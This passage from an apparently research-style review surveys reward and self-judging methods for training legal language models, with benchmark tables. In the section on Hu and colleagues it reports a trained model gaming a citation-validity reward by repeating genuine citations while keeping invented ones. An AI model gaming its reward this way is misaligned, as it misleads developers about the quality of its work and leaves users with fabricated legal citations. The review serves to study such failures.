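| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 | 60.3 | 41.5 |

Most self-judging experiments have used models of the weaker sizes. If Llama-3.1-8B chose the preferred answers for DPO as accurately as it does here, about one pair in three would train the policy in the wrong direction. The Llama models might do better in English. But the benchmark is probably easier than real self-judging, because its paired answers differ clearly in score, while answers from a single model are often similar in quality. It also leaves out the pairs on which the student and the automatic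 scores disagreed, which likely include the most debatable ones.

Legal training did not produce a better judge. LegalOne-8B, a model specialized for law, beat Qwen3-8B by 7 points on recalling the law but trailed it by almost 16 on drafting, scoring little better than chance. Drafting was among the harder tasks for many judges, perhaps because drafting questions are more than four times as long as average.

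A smaller test comes closer to self-judging, because all the candidates came from one model. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 50 questions from each of two other legal benchmarks, and different judges picked the best. A single answer scored 51.0 on average. Selection by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score to 54.3, but Qwen3-8B raised it only to 51.9. With so few questions, that 0.9-point gain could easily be chance.

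Giving the judge a reference answer helped more than training it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.3% with references, but only to 79.0% at best after training on 39,000 pairs scored by GPT-5.2. However, a reference answer is a form of answer label. References also did not help Qwen3-8B with drafting, where its accuracy slipped from 70.6% to 69.0%. Having the judge write its own rubric first was not a reliable substitute. Kimi K2.5's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 71.8% when it did so, and the researchers suspect that models write generic criteria, such as clarity, that miss the legal issue.

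An appendix examines whether judges favour their own answers. For pairs in which the judge had written one of the answers, it compares how often the judge chose that answer with how often the answer was labelled better. Every judge listed chose its own answers less often than they were labelled better. This is weaker evidence against self-preference than it seems, because random mistakes can produce the same result. Suppose a model wrote the better answer in 80% of its pairs and judges correctly 80% of the time, whoever the author is. It will pick its own answer in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, 12 points below the labelled rate, even though it has no bias for or against its own answers.

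### Legal∆: rewarding reasoning that raises confidence

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, brought a confidence score into legal training. They reward a chain for making the model more confident in its answer than it would be without any reasoning. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the reward is

reward = correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

ΔQ = Q(answer, given question and reasoning) − Q(answer, given question)

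Q is the average raw score the model gives the answer's tokens, before conversion to probabilities. σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, so it gives 0.5 when the reasoning makes no difference. Correctness comes from comparing the answer with an answer label.

The table applies the formula to four chains that predict the charge in a criminal case.

| Predicted charge | ΔQ | Reward | GRPO advantage |
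|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +5 | 0.73 | +1.31 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.50 | +0.46 |
| Correct | −5 | 0.27 | −0.39 |
| Wrong | +5 | 0 | −1.38 |

A wrong chain gets no reward however confident the model is, so confidence only ranks the correct chains. The ranking can still affect training a good deal. Here, training makes the third chain less likely even though its answer is right. If all four chains were correct, an ordinary answer reward would provide no training signal, and confidence alone would determine which chains to reinforce.

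Raw scores are an odd measure of confidence, however, because adding 10 to the score of every possible token raises Q by 10 but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If this happened only when the reasoning was present, σ would rise from 0.50 to 0.88 with no increase in the model's confidence in its answer. Dai and colleagues treat the rise in raw scores during training as a sign of growing confidence, but their reward directly favours higher scores. Progressive Reasoning Gain, the measure in HyTuning, avoids this problem by comparing probabilities.

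The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already aligned model, to imitate 450 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it with GRPO on 6,981 questions with known answers. Its average score over five legal tasks rose from 61.4% to 71.4%, compared with 63.7% after DPO. The gain was smaller on five tests outside the training tasks, from 76.6% to 78.5%. The method uses no preference labels, but relies on answer labels and reasoning from a teacher model.

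Dai and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the 14B model. The figures are percentages, and the average weights the five tasks equally.

| | Average | Sentence length | Sums of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.5 | 42.6 | 76.8 |
| Imitating the teacher only | 67.6 | 45.1 | 78.2 |
| Imitation, then GRPO without confidence | 70.5 | 56.2 | 79.8 |
| GRPO with confidence, no imitation | 72.0 | 57.3 | 77.6 |
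| Full method | 73.5 | 67.1 | 79.4 |

Confidence therefore added about 3 of the 10 points gained. Almost three-quarters of that gain came from better predictions of the length of prison sentences, and confidence made no real difference to calculating sums of money. The benefit may well be genuine, but these tests give little reason to expect it on every kind of legal question.

### Learning from teachers, rubrics and statutes

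Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, use a small model's judgement to find the arguments that mislead it.

1. The small model answers a yes/no question about a legal document and explains its reasoning.
2. A stronger model, which has the correct answer, diagnoses any mistake and describes it in general terms, such as treating a conditional right as absolute.
3. The stronger model writes two new answers, one that makes this kind of mistake and one that avoids it.
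4. The small model estimates the probability that each answer is correct. The program keeps the pair only if the flawed answer scores higher by a set margin.
5. The small model trains on the pairs that remain, first by imitating the sound answers and then with DPO.

LegalDrill trains the small model to prefer the sound answer even if that model scores the flawed answer 0.7 and the sound one 0.4, because the stronger model has already labelled the pair. Ordinary self-judging would train the small model to prefer the flawed answer in this case.

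With Qwen3-30B as the teacher, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 79% to 96% on questions about consumer contracts and from 47% to 85% on privacy policies. With GPT-4o as the teacher, it reached only 60% on privacy policies, where GPT-4o itself scored 67%. Li and colleagues do not report results without the filter, so it is unknown how much the small model's own verdict helps. The method needs correct answers, which legal experts supplied for its two private sets of financial documents, although Li and colleagues describe it as avoiding scarce expert annotations.

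*LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria for style, content and reasoning that the researchers defined with legal experts. A program scores style by how closely the text resembles real Chinese court judgments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores the content and, where a task has no prescribed steps, the reasoning. The researchers turned these scores into better/worse pairs and trained a separate reward model for each quality. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with style out of 10 and the other scores out of 100.

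| | Style | Content | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| DPO on the rubric pairs | 5.2 | 58.1 | 54.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.3 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with reference-based rewards | 8.4 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the reward models | 8.5 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

The reward models score outputs without reference answers, and using them raised the content score by 6 points over fine-tuning alone. The reasoning score barely changed. Style improved the most, but a letter written in the style of a court judgment can still give a tenant the wrong filing deadline.

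*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) addresses two imbalances in legal training. The first is between the reasoning and the final answer. The reasoning in the paper's data is about four times as long as the answer, and ordinary imitation counts every token equally, so the reasoning gets about 80% of the weight. The paper's method averages the loss over each part separately and gives the two parts equal weight. On a benchmark of Chinese court cases, this raised Qwen3-8B's score from 64.1 to 76.7 out of 100, compared with 74.0 for ordinary imitation.

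The second imbalance is between rewards. GRPO uses a reward for correct answers throughout training and combines it with six others, one at a time, for qualities such as format and formal language. When the score on a separate development set stops improving, the program drops the current extra reward and returns to the best saved version of the model. The final score with this method was 77.9, compared with 76.8 for the answer reward alone and 76.7 for all the rewards at once.

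One of the six rewards, the share of statute citations that match a real provision in a database, shows why the program needs to be able to drop rewards during training. When Hu and colleagues kept this reward on throughout training, it rose from 0.54 to 0.93, but the score for applying the right law rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat genuine citations, and the average number of citations per answer rose from about 3 to more than 12. An answer with two genuine and two invented citations scores 0.5. Adding ten repeats of the genuine ones raises the score to 12/14, or 0.86, even though both invented citations remain. When the program could drop the reward, answers averaged about 4 citations and the score for applying the right law reached 0.681.

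The policy learned to exploit this reward even though it came from a database of real statutes, a firmer standard than a model's opinion of its own work. The developers could see the problem because they had known answers to compare with the policy's outputs.

### No known experiment with self-judging alone

As of early December 2026, there was no known legal experiment that used neither answer labels nor an outside scorer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, came closest. (This is a different group from the one behind LexReward.) Their GRPO reward is

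reward = 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × validity

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the aligned model that training started from, scores the validity of the legal reasoning as 0, 1 or 2. But it compares the reasoning with the known answer, and its score adds at most 0.2 to the reward. A correct, well-formatted chain with no validity points gets a reward of 1.0, while a wrong one with full points gets 0.3.

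The table shows how far each method relies on the model's own judgement. None of them uses preference labels from lawyers.

| | Answer labels | Other models and tools | What the trained model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal∆ | Yes | DeepSeek-R1 writes 450 chains | Ranks the correct chains by confidence |
| LegalDrill | Yes | Qwen3-30B or GPT-4o writes the pairs | Reveals which pairs mislead it |
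| LexReward | Not when scoring | DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores answers | Nothing |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | DeepSeek-R1 writes chains; Gemini 3 Pro and a statute database score answers | Tests whether a teacher's chain leads it to the known answer |
| Unilaw-R1 | Yes | DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 write and select chains | Its starting version gives the validity score |

It would be fairly easy to run the missing experiment by training a model on its own majority votes on legal exam questions and using the correct answers only for testing. JEC-QA, a public dataset, has 26,365 such questions with four options each. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, four-option questions caused problems because wrong answers often matched. Wrong answers might match less often on legal exam questions that allow several correct options, since these have 15 possible combinations.

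*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes another way to avoid human raters. The model translates legal rules into a program, and the reward depends on whether the program passes a formal checker and a set of tests. This resembles training on proofs that Lean has checked. Experts still provide the first translations, and the tests come from legal commentary and worked examples. A checker could confirm that the program calculates a late fee correctly, but someone would still have to decide whether a landlord gave "reasonable" notice.

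### Why votes and confidence are less reliable in law

The answer to a legal question depends on the jurisdiction. A tenant might ask how long they have to respond to an eviction notice without saying where they live. If much of the model's training text comes from a jurisdiction that allows five days, most of its reasoning chains may answer five days, and rewarding agreement will strengthen that answer for tenants everywhere. The model should ask where the tenant lives, but a chain that asks a question has no final answer to match the majority's. The problem doesn't arise with exam questions because the exam fixes the jurisdiction.

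Supplying the relevant law with the question helps. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, whose benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench, used DPO to train models to prefer answers that the supplied passages support. Training mainly on criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria also improved their judgements on US legal tests, by 16.2 points on one about housing statutes. The two countries' laws differ, but the skill of checking an answer against a passage seems to carry over.

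Statutes also change, and the newest version does not always apply. A court may use the old time limit for a contract signed before an amendment and the new limit for one signed after it. If the chains of reasoning leave out the signing date, they can agree on the wrong version. The model may also be biased towards the old rule, as with treatment guidelines.

Invented citations are hard to catch with either kind of reward. An agreement reward gives full credit to a chain of reasoning that reaches the most common conclusion, even if it cites a case that does not exist. A confidence reward averages the model's certainty over all the tokens in a long letter. Because citations follow a rigid format, doubt about the case name or number may affect only a few of those tokens.

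The Victorian benchmark gives some evidence of how well average log-probability identifies the better of two legal answers. Its 156 test pairs include questions that the supplied passages can't answer, where the better response is to decline. Before any extra training, Gemma 2 2B gave the better response a higher average log-probability in 61.8% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 8 points. That is better than chance but a weak basis for training. Other models wrote the responses, so the test does not measure how well Gemma would rank its own.

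The qualities that matter also vary with the question. For example, *Mecellem Models* (2026), which evaluates Turkish legal text, notes that accurate statute citations may matter most for a regulatory question, and the right precedents for a case-law question. Average confidence weights every token equally, so it cannot account for this difference.

Some legal questions have defensible answers on both sides. If five of eight reasoning chains conclude that a landlord's notice was valid and three conclude that it was not, the split may fairly reflect the law. An agreement reward would push the model towards certainty that the notice was valid. The model would then become less likely to produce the opposing arguments that the tenant's lawyer needs.

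Answer labels do not always settle such questions well either. In an example from Li and colleagues, an app's privacy policy lists a Wi-Fi address among the data the app may collect and refers to another section on advertising. The question is whether the policy describes advertising networks or other third parties collecting that address. The teacher's preferred answer is yes. Its rejected answer includes the objection that the clause mentions only the app, and training treats this objection as a logical error. A careful lawyer who read only that clause might make the same objection.
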